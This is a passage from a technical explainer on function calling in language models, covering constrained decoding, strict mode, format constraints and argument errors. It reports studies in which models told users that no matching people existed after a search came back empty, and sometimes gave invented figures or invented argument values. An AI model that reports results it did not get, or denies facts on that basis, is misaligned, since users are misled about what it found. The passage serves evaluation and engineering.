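Constrained decoding gives different results from letting the model write freely and keeping only the valid calls. The mask removes tokens that make a valid ending impossible, but it doesn't account for how likely the model was to write a valid ending after each remaining token.

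Suppose the user wants only colleagues to see the lunch. Neither value of `visibility`, "public" or "private", quite fits. The model gives "public" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, but mostly because "public" begins "public to team", which the schema doesn't allow. It would stop after "public", producing a valid value, only 10% of the time. It gives "private" a probability of 0.4 and would stop there 90% of the time.

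To choose correctly among valid calls, the software would have to weight each token by its chance of leading to one. Let $c(yv)$ be the probability that the model, writing freely after $y$ and $v$, ends with a valid call. Then

$$p(v \mid y, \text{valid}) = \frac{p(v \mid y)\,c(yv)}{\sum_{u} p(u \mid y)\,c(yu)}$$

which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives from Bayes' rule. For "public" this is

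$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.42} \approx 0.14$$

Masking in effect replaces $c$ with 1 for every allowed token. "Public" therefore keeps its 0.6, and after the model writes it, the mask allows only the closing quotation mark.

| Method | "private" | "public" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 36% | 6% | 58% |
| Masking each token | 40% | 60% | 0% |
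| Conditioning on a valid whole | 86% | 14% | 0% |

Masking raises the chance of "private" by only four percentage points but makes "public" ten times as likely. In most of those "public" cases, the call would have raised an error without the constraint, but now the application creates a public event unnoticed.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), Park, Wang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit strings that begin with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model began with 0 about half the time, and from there the mask allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a model with no preference among the 17 strings this grammar allows. It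 should write 00000 one time in 17, but under masking it does so half the time.

Park and colleagues call sampling from the correct distribution grammar-aligned decoding. Doing this exactly is impractical because $c$ depends on every possible continuation. Their algorithm approximates it by generating many outputs and recording how much probability the mask removed along each path, which gradually improves its estimates of $c$. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that this can take thousands of samples to start converging. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for the complete output, which gives it a chance to learn which openings lead to bad outputs.

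For most function calls the distortion is probably small. If a model would almost always write a valid call anyway, $c$ is close to 1 for every likely token and the two formulas give nearly the same result. The distortion becomes a problem when the schema cannot represent what the model would otherwise write. In the lunch example, adding "team" to the enum would fix this if the calendar supports that setting.

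### Strict mode

OpenAI introduced strict mode in August 2024, together with a new version of GPT-4o. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, the 2023 version of GPT-4 produced matching output less than 40% of the time. The new model reached 93% through training alone and 100% with constrained decoding. These models are long out of date, but the results suggest that training can prevent most schema errors and constrained decoding can prevent the rest.

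OpenAI and Anthropic now both let developers add `"strict": true` to a function's definition. Each supports only part of JSON Schema:

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Formats such as `date-time` and `email` | Supported | Supported |
| `pattern` (a regular expression) | Supported | Simple patterns only |
| `minimum` and `maximum` for numbers | Supported | Not supported |
| Limits on the length of an array | Supported | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
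| Recursive schemas | Supported | Not supported |
| `additionalProperties` | Must be false | Must be false |

Anthropic's strict mode should accept `create_event` as it stands. OpenAI's rejects it, because OpenAI requires every parameter to appear under `required` and has developers mark optional ones by allowing null.

Strict mode enforces `format`, unlike an ordinary validator, so the model can no longer put "Thursday lunchtime" in `start`. But once it has begun the call, it must write a full date and time even if the user never gave one. OpenAI warns in its guide to structured outputs that the model may make up values when the input doesn't fit the schema, because it always tries to follow it.

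According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a request fails with an error if its schema contains an unsupported keyword, such as one that sets a minimum duration of five minutes. The developer can enforce the minimum in code or, for a small range, list the allowed whole numbers in an enum, as Anthropic does for the number of passengers in its flight-booking example.

**Compilation and caching.** Turning a schema into a grammar takes time, so the first request with a new schema is slower. Anthropic keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. Changing a schema's structure or the set of tools requires recompiling, but rewording a description does not. A request can include at most 20 strict tools, and compilation times out after 180 seconds. Anthropic first suggests that developers who hit these limits reserve strict mode for tools where a schema violation would cause real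 problems.

OpenAI said in 2024 that typical schemas took under ten seconds to process and complex ones up to a minute. Its current function-calling guide mentions this delay only for fine-tuned models.

When a developer asks for strict mode with an incompatible schema, OpenAI rejects the request. If the developer leaves the setting out, the older Chat Completions API doesn't use strict mode, while the newer Responses API tries to convert the schema to a strict one and, if it can't, falls back to ordinary function calling without an error. The only sign of this fallback is `strict: false` on the tool in the response. A developer who relies on the default should check for it or set `strict` explicitly. OpenAI also switches strict mode off when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn.

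**Anthropic's exceptions.** Anthropic's page on strict tool use promises that there is "no need to validate and retry tool calls", but its page on structured outputs lists three cases in which the output may not match the schema:

- **Refusals.** If Claude declines a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. The request still returns a success code, and the developer pays for the tokens.
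- **Truncation.** If the reply reaches the token limit, the JSON may be incomplete.
- **Capitalisation.** Claude may return an enum value with different capitals, usually at the start of a word that follows a space. In Anthropic's example, the schema has "Conversation topic 3" and the output has "Conversation Topic 3".

The application can recognise a refusal or a truncated reply from the `stop_reason` in the response. OpenAI's strict mode has the same two exceptions. Nothing flags a change in capitalisation, so Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when they compare enum values and to avoid values that differ only in case.

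### Do constraints make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) started a long argument by reporting that strict formats can hurt a model's reasoning. But the effect depended on the task. On DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better when it had to answer in JSON, perhaps because this narrowed the possible answers. dottxt, which makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines, replied that the comparison was unfair.

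Two things change when a developer switches on structured output. The prompt now asks for a format, and the decoder now enforces it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two by running the same prompts with and without the constraint. They tested six open-weight models and four commercial ones on maths, science and logic questions. Here are some of their results for JSON on 500 competition maths problems, as changes in percentage points from answers in free text:

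| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4% | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.9% | −0.5 | +2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.8% | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.3% | +2.1 | +4.7 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that requesting a format causes most of the loss in performance, and enforcing it causes less. Across all formats and tasks, they put the open-weight models' average loss at 3.9 points from the request and 1.6 from enforcement. Enforcement had a larger effect in the case closest to function calling, maths in JSON, where the six open-weight models lost an average of about 6.6 points from the request and another 4.3 from enforcement.

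The three commercial models in the table lost almost no accuracy, and gained a little with enforcement. GPT-5.4 nano seems to have learned to maintain its accuracy only in JSON. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML, its accuracy on the maths problems fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that masking cannot hurt under certain conditions. The prompt and the model's reasoning must stay the same, and the schema must allow the correct answer $Y^*$. At each step, masking divides the probability of the next correct token by $Z_t$, the total probability of the allowed tokens. Since $Z_t$ is never more than 1,

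$$q(Y^*) = \frac{p(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq p(Y^*)$$

This is compatible with what Park and colleagues found. In the lunch example, masking did raise the chance of "private" from 36% to 40%. The proof compares masking with unconstrained writing, where an invalid answer counts as wrong, and does not cover how much more likely wrong valid answers become.

Nguyen and colleagues also found gains in practice, especially when the constraint carried information about the answer. In one task, the model joins the last letters of four names. They let the model reason freely, then constrained its final answer to exactly four letters. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. An enum or a date format in a function's schema can help in the same way.

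*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern from Lee and colleagues. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy figure) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The proof doesn't rule out such losses, because it assumes the reasoning stays fixed. If the model has to reason inside the JSON, the constraint can change the reasoning as well as the answer.

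The worst result for function calling probably occurred because the model had too little room to reason. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini had to answer hard maths problems through a function call. Its accuracy was 10%, compared with 34% when the prompt asked for JSON with a long schema. The model went straight to the arguments and wrote a median of 328 tokens, compared with 752 when it could reason step by step in plain text. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) predicts that models with under 3 billion parameters will be affected most, because they depend on writing out intermediate steps and because following a schema takes up more of their capacity.

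The remedy is to let the model reason before the constraint begins. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the open-weight models, with 72 comparisons each. Answering in free text and reformatting in a second request significantly improved accuracy in 42 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Switching on the model's hidden reasoning improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model reasons and answers in a single reply, writing freely until it produces a trigger token that turns on the constraint.

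In 2024, OpenAI suggested putting a field for reasoning at the start of the schema. With Anthropic's models, a parameter that asks for step-by-step reasoning can now trigger a refusal, so Anthropic tells developers to ask for a short explanation instead.

Strict mode is unlikely to make the arguments noticeably worse for a current commercial model that reasons before it calls. The risk is higher for a small open-weight model, and for any model that has to work out an argument while writing it, such as the total price of an order. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their results to function calling, where the schema often encodes what counts as correct. A developer can check the effect on a particular application by running the same requests with strict mode on and off.

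### One model, several hosts

Many companies can host the same open-weight model, and each has to set up the software that presents the function definitions to the model and extracts the call from its output. A mistake in either step can produce bad calls even if the model is good.

Kimi K2 is the best-documented case. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes a test for comparing the companies that host the model. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 calls on the test's 4,000 requests, and all of them followed the schema. The vLLM project's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match this result using vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and calls the first results "broken".

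Moonshot also publishes results for other hosts. For Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives these figures:

| Service | Calls | Calls that obey the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 100% |
| Moonshot AI Turbo | 1,984 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% |

Fireworks, an American hosting company, made no schema errors, but it made 13% fewer calls than Moonshot's standard service. The two Moonshot services differ by only about 1%, so the gap is unlikely to be random variation. A developer who looked only at the schema column would miss it. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a check for such gaps, which scores how consistently a host's model decides to call a tool.

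*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists other differences between hosts, including how much text they accept and quantization (storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory). A developer who changes hosts should therefore repeat any function-calling tests, even though the model's name stays the same.

### Validate and retry

Without strict mode, an application can let the model write freely and check each call before running it. If a call fails the check, the application sends the validator's message back as the tool's output, and the model tries again. Retrying is safe even for functions with lasting effects, because the rejected call never ran. Mavrin's software, for example, retries malformed calls up to ten times.

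Retries work well when errors are rare and random. If a model writes a valid call 93% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of three failures in a row is $0.07^3$, or about 1 in 2,900. The average number of attempts is $1/0.93$, or about 1.08, so retrying adds few extra attempts. In the lunch example, only 42% of attempts are valid, so the application would need 2.4 attempts on average.

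Retrying takes extra attempts but avoids the distortion that masking causes. Drawing complete outputs until one is valid is called rejection sampling, and Park and colleagues point out that it gives exactly the correct distribution. It would produce "private" 86% of the time. This is strictly true only if the application repeats the original request unchanged. Adding an error message changes the context and therefore the probabilities, though usually for the better, because the message identifies the mistake.

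A validator also works with any model and can enforce rules that strict mode doesn't support, such as `minimum` in Anthropic's version. If developers use both, the validator mostly has to enforce those extra rules and catch the documented exceptions.

Retries are less useful when the model has a reason to repeat the error. If `start` is missing because the user never gave a time, the message "start is required" may lead the model to invent one when it should ask. More retries would also have done little for gpt-oss, which kept calling `apply_patch` until Mavrin defined it.

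## Choosing the right values

A call can satisfy its schema and still contain a wrong value, such as the wrong day for lunch with Priya. Most failed calls by strong models now seem to be of this kind. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited the failed calls of seven frontier models and found that only 2.1% broke the schema, while the rest were schema-valid but contained a wrong value.

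Yu and colleagues describe the audit as preliminary and don't name the seven models, so the figure is only a rough guide. Schema errors can still dominate when a prompt doesn't make the expected format clear. In one of their later tests, which asked for the arguments as plain JSON, GPT-5.4 got 5.7% of calls right on questions from BFCL because it failed to produce output that the software could parse. With three examples in the prompt, it got 61.6% right.

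### Nested, dependent and copied values

Yu and colleagues give three main reasons why values go wrong. One is deep nesting, where an argument contains lists of objects that contain further lists. Suppose the calendar assistant also has a `find_events` function, and the user asks for lunches with Priya in Soho:

```json
{
  "filters": [
    {"field": "attendee", "values": ["Priya"]},
    {"field": "location", "values": ["Soho"]}
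  ]
}
```

Constrained decoding would keep the brackets in order, but it would also allow "Soho" as an attendee and "Priya" as a location.

Fields can also depend on each other. If `create_event` had a `repeat` parameter, a weekly lunch would need an end date but a single lunch wouldn't. One networking function in the study needs a `NextHopId` only when `NextHopType` is "RouterInterface". JSON Schema can express such rules, but API publishers rarely use it for this. They put the rule in the description instead, so the model has to apply it without help from a validator.

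The model may also have to copy a value from the result of an earlier call. To move the lunch, it must give `update_event` the event's identifier, which the user never mentions and only a calendar search can supply. Real results can contain dozens of fields and several layers of nesting. A calendar search might return identifiers for both the event and the weekly series it belongs to, and a validator would accept either.

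### ParamBench

To measure these difficulties, Yu and colleagues built ParamBench, a set of 1,022 calls to 81 functions for managing cloud networks. Some calls come from verified records of an industrial troubleshooting system, and the researchers synthesised the rest from the functions' schemas. The model receives the right function, an instruction and the results of earlier calls, so it only has to fill in the values.

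A fixed rule gives each call the first of five levels that it fits:

| Level | Depth of nesting | Fields that depend on another | Values from earlier results | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 102 |
| 2 | Up to 1 | 0 | At most 1, from the top layer | 198 |
| 3 | Up to 2 | 0 | Any number | 208 |
| 4 | Up to 3 | At least 1 | Any number | 256 |
| 5 | All other calls | | | 258 |

In one level-5 call, a user reports slow database queries and asks for performance curves from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time. The model has to take the database's identifier from an earlier result, work out which three metrics fit the description, and convert the times to UTC (19:00 on the previous day to 01:00).

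The levels are only a rough measure of difficulty. A call with three layers of nesting and no dependent fields is level 5, but adding a dependent field moves it down to level 4. The database call takes four plain strings, so the printed rule would put it at level 4 at most, but the researchers label it level 5.

Four frontier models, all since superseded, were tested on 293 of the calls. These are the results with three examples in the prompt. Unlike exact match, field F1 gives partial credit. It combines the share of the model's fields that are correct with the share of the reference's fields that the model found.

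| Model | Exact match | Field F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 80.9 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 39.2% | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.9% | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.5% | 78.5 |

With 293 calls, each exact-match score is uncertain by five or six points either way, so the ranking is unreliable. The gap between the columns is largely because an exact match requires every argument to be right. If a model gets each of five arguments right 80% of the time, independently, it gets the whole call right only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time.

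Yu and colleagues report scores by level only for Qwen3-8B, after fine-tuning it on similar calls. It got 85% of the level-1 calls right and almost none at level 5. Some of the failures on hard calls may be due to flaws in the benchmark. The researchers checked that each synthesised reference answer was schema-valid and had the right structure, but neither check shows that its values are correct or that no other answer would be acceptable.

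### Predicting a wrong value before the model writes it

Sun and colleagues used a linear probe to predict whether a task needed a tool. Yu and colleagues trained one to predict whether an argument would be correct. Just before the model writes the value of parameter $j$, the software copies the activations $h_j$ from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The probe turns them into a probability:

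$$r_j = \sigma(w \cdot h_j + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To fit $w$ and $b$, the researchers had the model fill in calls with known answers and marked each value right or wrong.

The probe's AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the usual measure of a model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own tokens. Some of the probe's success may come from recognising which parameters are hard. If region names are usually right and copied identifiers usually wrong, a probe can score well by telling the two kinds of parameter apart, without detecting anything about the particular value.

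The probe worked almost as well on a later version of the same model, scoring 0.982. On NESTFUL, a benchmark in which later calls use the results of earlier ones, its score dropped to 0.770 for Qwen3-8B and 0.711 for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer would therefore have to train a new probe for each application, using calls from that application with known answers. Like Sun and colleagues' probe, this one doesn't work through most commercial APIs.

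### Filtering training data

Companies often have plenty of user requests in their logs but few with a correct call attached, because an expert has to write and check each one. A model can generate calls for the remaining requests and train on those, but many will be wrong, and a validator will pass nearly all of them. Yu and colleagues use the probe to filter them:

1. They fine-tune the model on the small set of calls with known answers.
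2. They train a probe on the fine-tuned model.
3. The model writes seven calls for each of the other requests.
4. The software averages the probe's scores over the parameters of each call. It keeps the best call for a request if its average passes a threshold, usually 0.9 or 0.95.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model again, on the known answers and the calls that the filter kept.

Tests of this approach used five open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and seven benchmarks, including ParamBench. The table gives the average exact-match score for each training method.

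| Training data | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 19.7% |
| Known answers | 51.6% |
| Known answers and all the model's own calls | 53.9% |
| Known answers and its most probable calls | 44.2% |
| Known answers and its majority choices | 48.9% |
| Known answers and calls chosen by the probe | 59.6% |

The rise from 19.7% to 51.6% is weak evidence about how well the models choose values. They had no earlier training in following instructions and often failed to produce a well-formed set of arguments, which ordinary fine-tuning mostly fixed. The further eight points from the probe are better evidence. They can't come from extra data alone, because choosing the same number of calls by token probability lowered the score. Models trained with the probe-filtered data also scored higher than those trained with the known answers in all 35 combinations of model and benchmark, though each result comes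 from a single training run. On ParamBench, the five models averaged 12.1% without training, 21.2% with the known answers and 30.3% with the filtered calls.

### Choosing among several calls

The same probe can help without retraining. The model writes 13 versions of a call, and the software uses the probe's scores to submit the best one, to assemble a call from the best-scoring fields, or to drop fields that probably don't belong. After the filtered training, this raised exact match by another 4.6 points on average over two benchmarks. Nearly all of the gain was on ParamBench, and the gain on ComplexFuncBench was about one point.

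This use is limited because the probe reads the activations before the model writes the value. Two versions of a call that differ only in their last value get the same score, so the probe can rank versions only if they differ earlier.

With both methods, Qwen3-8B improved on its ordinary fine-tuned version by 3 points at level 2, 11 at level 3, 5 at level 4 and 12 at level 5. Its overall score on ParamBench was 33.1%, still below all four frontier models. It beat them on three other benchmarks, including BFCL. But it had trained on examples from each benchmark, while the frontier models saw only three examples, so it had a better chance to learn each benchmark's criteria for a correct answer.

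### Terms that the server doesn't recognise

Sometimes nothing in the model's context determines the right value. Many services accept only certain words for a parameter, and the documentation may not list them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, give an example from a commercial service for finding people by job and company. They made four calls that differ only in how they write the job level and the company size:

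| Seniority | Employees | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Left out | 160,884 |

All four calls returned a success code and no error. The service doesn't recognise `vice_president`, so it returned an empty list. It ignored the range with a hyphen, so that call returned the same number of people as the one with no range. The ignored range is harder to notice, since an empty list at least looks suspicious.

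Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions to find out how often documentation leaves room for such mistakes. Only 7.5% of the parameters had an enum, and only 15.2% had an enum, a pattern, a format or a numeric limit. Not all of the remaining 85% are dangerous, because many parameters, such as a person's name, have no fixed list of values, and this definition counts even a true-or-false parameter with no other keyword as unconstrained. A search for values listed in a description but missing from the schema found them in just 0.3% of parameters. Still, 40.1% of the documents contained at least one rule of some kind that appeared only in prose.

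They then tested how live services respond to bad values. For each parameter, they made one call without it, one with a valid value, and one with an altered value that a language model might write. The service had interpreted the altered value correctly if it returned the same results as for the valid one, and had discarded it if the results matched the call without the parameter. They scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. Excluding those the services interpreted correctly, all 111 calls that broke a rule in the schema produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed without producing an error.

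The calls behind this contrast went through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' APIs through one interface, and Monid's validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the requests reached the vendors. The result therefore shows what a validator can do with a machine-readable rule, not that vendors who write better schemas also run more careful servers.

All four authors list Monid as an affiliation. They disclose the connection and point out that the findings are unflattering to Monid's vendors. But the findings also support putting a validator in front of those vendors, which is part of what Monid provides. The audit of public documents doesn't depend on Monid, and the researchers released their code and a record of every call.

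### An example in place of a list

Li and colleagues next gave twelve models ordinary requests, such as finding people who work in human resources at American companies. The `department` parameter had the description "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." The service accepts at least seventeen terms, including `hr`, `support` and `it`, but returns nothing for `human_resources`, `customer_service` or `security`. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that failed.

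For two other parameters, whose descriptions listed every value, the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. When asked for people with a "verified" email address, they always wrote the service's term, `valid`.

When the researchers put the accepted departments into an enum, failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. Eleven of the twelve models made enough calls to compare, and all eleven improved. But the enum also gave the models the accepted terms for the first time. Results for the two other parameters suggest that a complete list in the description would have prevented most of the failures too. An enum also lets a validator catch values outside it, which the models wrote in 3 of 395 calls.

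The researchers chose requests whose most natural wording was not in the service's vocabulary, so neither figure is an error rate for ordinary use. A search for marketing staff, for example, works without any help because `marketing` is an accepted term. The result of 0 of 89 also does not mean that every search found the right people. One request was for engineers, but the accepted terms the researchers discovered include none for engineering. An enum makes the model choose another department, so the user may get a list of IT staff instead of an empty list.

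A car-sales service produced this kind of error even without an enum. One parameter's description read "Vehicle condition: used or new", although the parameter also accepts `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models wrote `used` in all 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars. Listing `cpo` in an enum fixed the error. A third service documented no values for its language parameter, but the models filled it correctly by using standard codes such as `en` and `fr`.

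### What the users were told

An empty result does no harm if the model doesn't assume it is correct. To test whether models make this assumption, Li and colleagues returned the real results to them and recorded their final answers. In 94 conversations, the last search returned nothing because of a bad search term, although the true answer was in the millions.

The models tried a different value in 11 of these conversations and never found one that worked. One model tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was `it`. Another removed the filter and got 42,619,384 people from every department.

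In 41% of the conversations, the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12%, the model gave a number that the search had not returned, such as 5 to 7 million engineers. Most answers included some caution, which is better than a flat denial, but the user still has to work out what went wrong without having seen the call.

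A language model classified these answers, so the percentages are approximate. In comparison conversations where the search worked, the models did not deny that the people existed, which suggests that the empty results caused the denials.

### Values lost between calls

In a longer task, the model may obtain the right value and still fail to use it several calls later. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) isolated this problem in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* with FuncBenchGen, a program that generates artificial tasks. Each task has functions with meaningless names, such as `func_yep`, and each function turns certain inputs into one output. The model starts with a few known values and must call the functions in a workable order to find a target value. A function that receives a wrong input returns a random number instead of an error.

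The researchers varied the number of calls that a task needs, and added irrelevant functions to some tasks. These are the success rates for three of the seven models, all from 2025:

| Model | 5 calls needed | 10 calls needed | 20 calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, roughly as it would if the model got each call right between 91% and 94% of the time, whatever the task's length, and never recovered from a mistake. So longer tasks may fail more often only because they have more steps, not because each step is harder.

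The models almost never called a function that didn't exist or gave the wrong number of inputs. In about 80% of GPT-5's errors, it used a value it had not yet obtained, usually because it had skipped the call that would have supplied it. In the other 20%, it had obtained the right value but passed a different one. In one task, GPT-5 called a function successfully, but four calls later it used the output of an irrelevant function instead of that function's output.

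Maekawa and colleagues tried a simple remedy, which was to attach a list of all the values found so far to every function's output. In the calendar, a search for the lunch might return this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "ev_482",
  "known_so_far": {
    "priya_email": "priya@example.com",
    "event_id": "ev_482"
  }
}
```

The list only repeats what is already in the conversation, including wrong values. Even so, it raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3% on tasks with five necessary calls. Most of the other models also improved, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 barely changed.

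Wrong values are harder to spot in the artificial tasks than in most real ones, because every value is a three-digit number. An email address in place of an event identifier would be much easier to notice. A developer can add the list with a small wrapper around the existing functions, so it's worth trying whenever a task needs several calls.

### Invented values

Models also fill in values that come from nowhere in the conversation. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) looked for these in 109 conversations written by people acting as both the user and the assistant. GPT-4o mini checked each argument in the tested models' calls. It accepted 72.4% of the arguments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models, and 36.3% of those from Claude 3 Haiku.

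These figures make invented values look more common than they were, because the judge had to reject any value that was not explicitly in the conversation. If a user asked to fly to Paris and the model correctly entered the airport code CDG, the judge would count the code as invented. It might also reject 10 December if the user had said "Thursday". The judge accepted only 83.1% of the arguments in the human writers' own calls, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 72%, was about 11 points below the human standard.

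The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. Measurement is still difficult, because a correctly inferred value and an invented one can both be missing from what the user said. A judge without a reference answer has to decide whether the context supports the value rather than whether the value appears in it.

### Reasoning about each argument

A model that works out a value before writing it should make fewer mistakes. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, give it room to do so inside the call. They add a text parameter called `think` to every function, and split each complicated parameter into a short explanation and a value:

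```json
"start": {
  "think": "Today is Monday 7 December, so Thursday is the 10th. Past lunches began at 12:30.",
  "value": "2026-12-10T12:30:00+00:00"
}
```

The explanation comes first so that it can influence the value. The software removes the explanations before it runs the function, so the function needs no changes.

To decide which parameters need an explanation, the software computes a score for each parameter $p$:

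$$\psi(p) = \sigma\big(\alpha_1\,\text{dep}(p) + \alpha_2\,\text{type}(p) + \alpha_3\,\text{constraint}(p)\big)$$

The three terms measure how much the parameter depends on others, how complex its type is, and how strict its rules are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights $\alpha$ set their relative importance. A parameter gets its own explanation if the score is above 0.6, which happens when the weighted sum in the brackets exceeds about 0.41.

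The gains were small. On ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use real web APIs, the share of completed tasks rose from 57.5% to 59.2% for GPT-4o and from 27.3% to 29.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The other five models also gained about two points. But GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the new arguments in 69.6% of comparisons and the old ones in 18.2%. Many of the arguments it preferred evidently didn't affect whether the task succeeded. When it preferred the old arguments, the function typically had a single simple parameter, and the extra reasoning added needless complexity.

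The models in both conditions already reasoned before each call, so the two-point gain measures what the extra explanations add beyond that reasoning. But Wei and colleagues also refined the wording of the `think` descriptions over five rounds of feedback, which may account for part of the gain. All the models were older and had no separate reasoning mode, so a current model that reasons before it calls would probably gain less.

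### Giving the model less to work out

Developers can prevent many wrong values by not asking the model for them. In its summary of OpenAI's advice, Analytics Vidhya's *OpenAI’s New Function Calling Guide* (2025) includes the rule that the model shouldn't have to fill in arguments the developer already knows. `create_event` breaks this rule. Its `start` parameter needs a UTC offset, which for London is +00:00 in December and +01:00 in July. The application already has the user's time zone, so the model should only have to give the local time:

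```json
"start_local": {
  "type": "string",
  "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}T[0-9]{2}:[0-9]{2}$",
  "description": "Start in the user's own time zone, as YYYY-MM-DDTHH:MM, e.g. 2026-12-01T09:00. The application adds the UTC offset."
}
```

The application can list the dates for the next two weeks in the prompt, with the weekday beside each, so the model can look up Thursday's date instead of calculating it. In a task with several steps, the code can pass an identifier directly from one function to the next so that the model cannot copy the wrong one.

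Where a parameter accepts only certain values, the schema should list them all in an enum. If the list is too long or changes too often for that, the developer can provide a function that looks up the right term. A complete list in the description also works fairly well. A single example after "e.g." is the worst choice because it can lead the model to make up similar terms. If users may ask for something the enum doesn't cover, it also needs a value for those requests. For the department search, the developer could add "none_of_these" and have the code reply that the service can't search for that department.

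For dates, ranges and codes, the description should state the format and give an example. Li, You and colleagues (2025) automated this in *Verification-Guided Context Optimization for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-editors*. A language model reads failed calls and rewrites the documentation, for example by adding "YYYY-MM-DD" to the description of a departure date that other models kept filling with ordinary text. The software keeps a revision only if accuracy improves. On a test with 100 common tools, the share of calls in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled in the parameters correctly rose from 57.5% to between 65% and 74%, depending on which model did the rewriting. The rewriting used correct answers from the same benchmark, so some of the gain may come from learning its conventions. In a real application, learning the local conventions is the purpose, and a developer with a few hundred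 checked calls can use the same method.

Complicated arguments may need a full example. Anthropic lets developers add sample inputs to a tool's definition in an `input_examples` field, and these inputs must match the tool's schema. According to *Advanced tool use*, these examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90% in internal tests. They help most with nested structures and conventions specific to one service, and least with standard formats such as email addresses. They can show the model how the parts of a call fit together, but they don't replace a list of allowed values.

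When a call contains an unknown term, the error message should name the parameter and list the accepted values. Monid's validator did this in all 113 of its rejections, whereas the vendors' own 14 rejections contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", which does not identify the problem. If a service returns empty results without an error and the developer can't change it, the application can repeat the search without the filter. Zero people with the filter and 42 million without it suggest a bad term, but the application must not give the user the unfiltered results as the answer.

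## Optional parameters: when to set them and when to leave them out

A model calling `create_event` has to find the right values for the required parameters, `title` and `start`. For the four optional parameters, it also has to decide whether to give a value. An event can exist without a location, but the model should still fill in `location` if the user named a restaurant.

### Absent, null, default or another value

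An optional parameter in a call can be absent, null, explicitly set to its default, or set to some other value. The function's code determines what happens in each case, and two functions in the same calendar tool can handle the same case differently.

Suppose `update_event` takes an event's identifier and the parameters the user wants to change. Its schema allows null, and passing null for a parameter clears its existing value. The calendar has a 60-minute lunch with Priya.

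| `duration_minutes` | In `create_event` | In `update_event`, for the 60-minute lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 30 minutes (the code supplies the default) | Stays at 60 minutes |
| `null` | Fails validation | Goes back to the default of 30 minutes |
| 30 | 30 minutes | Drops to 30 minutes |
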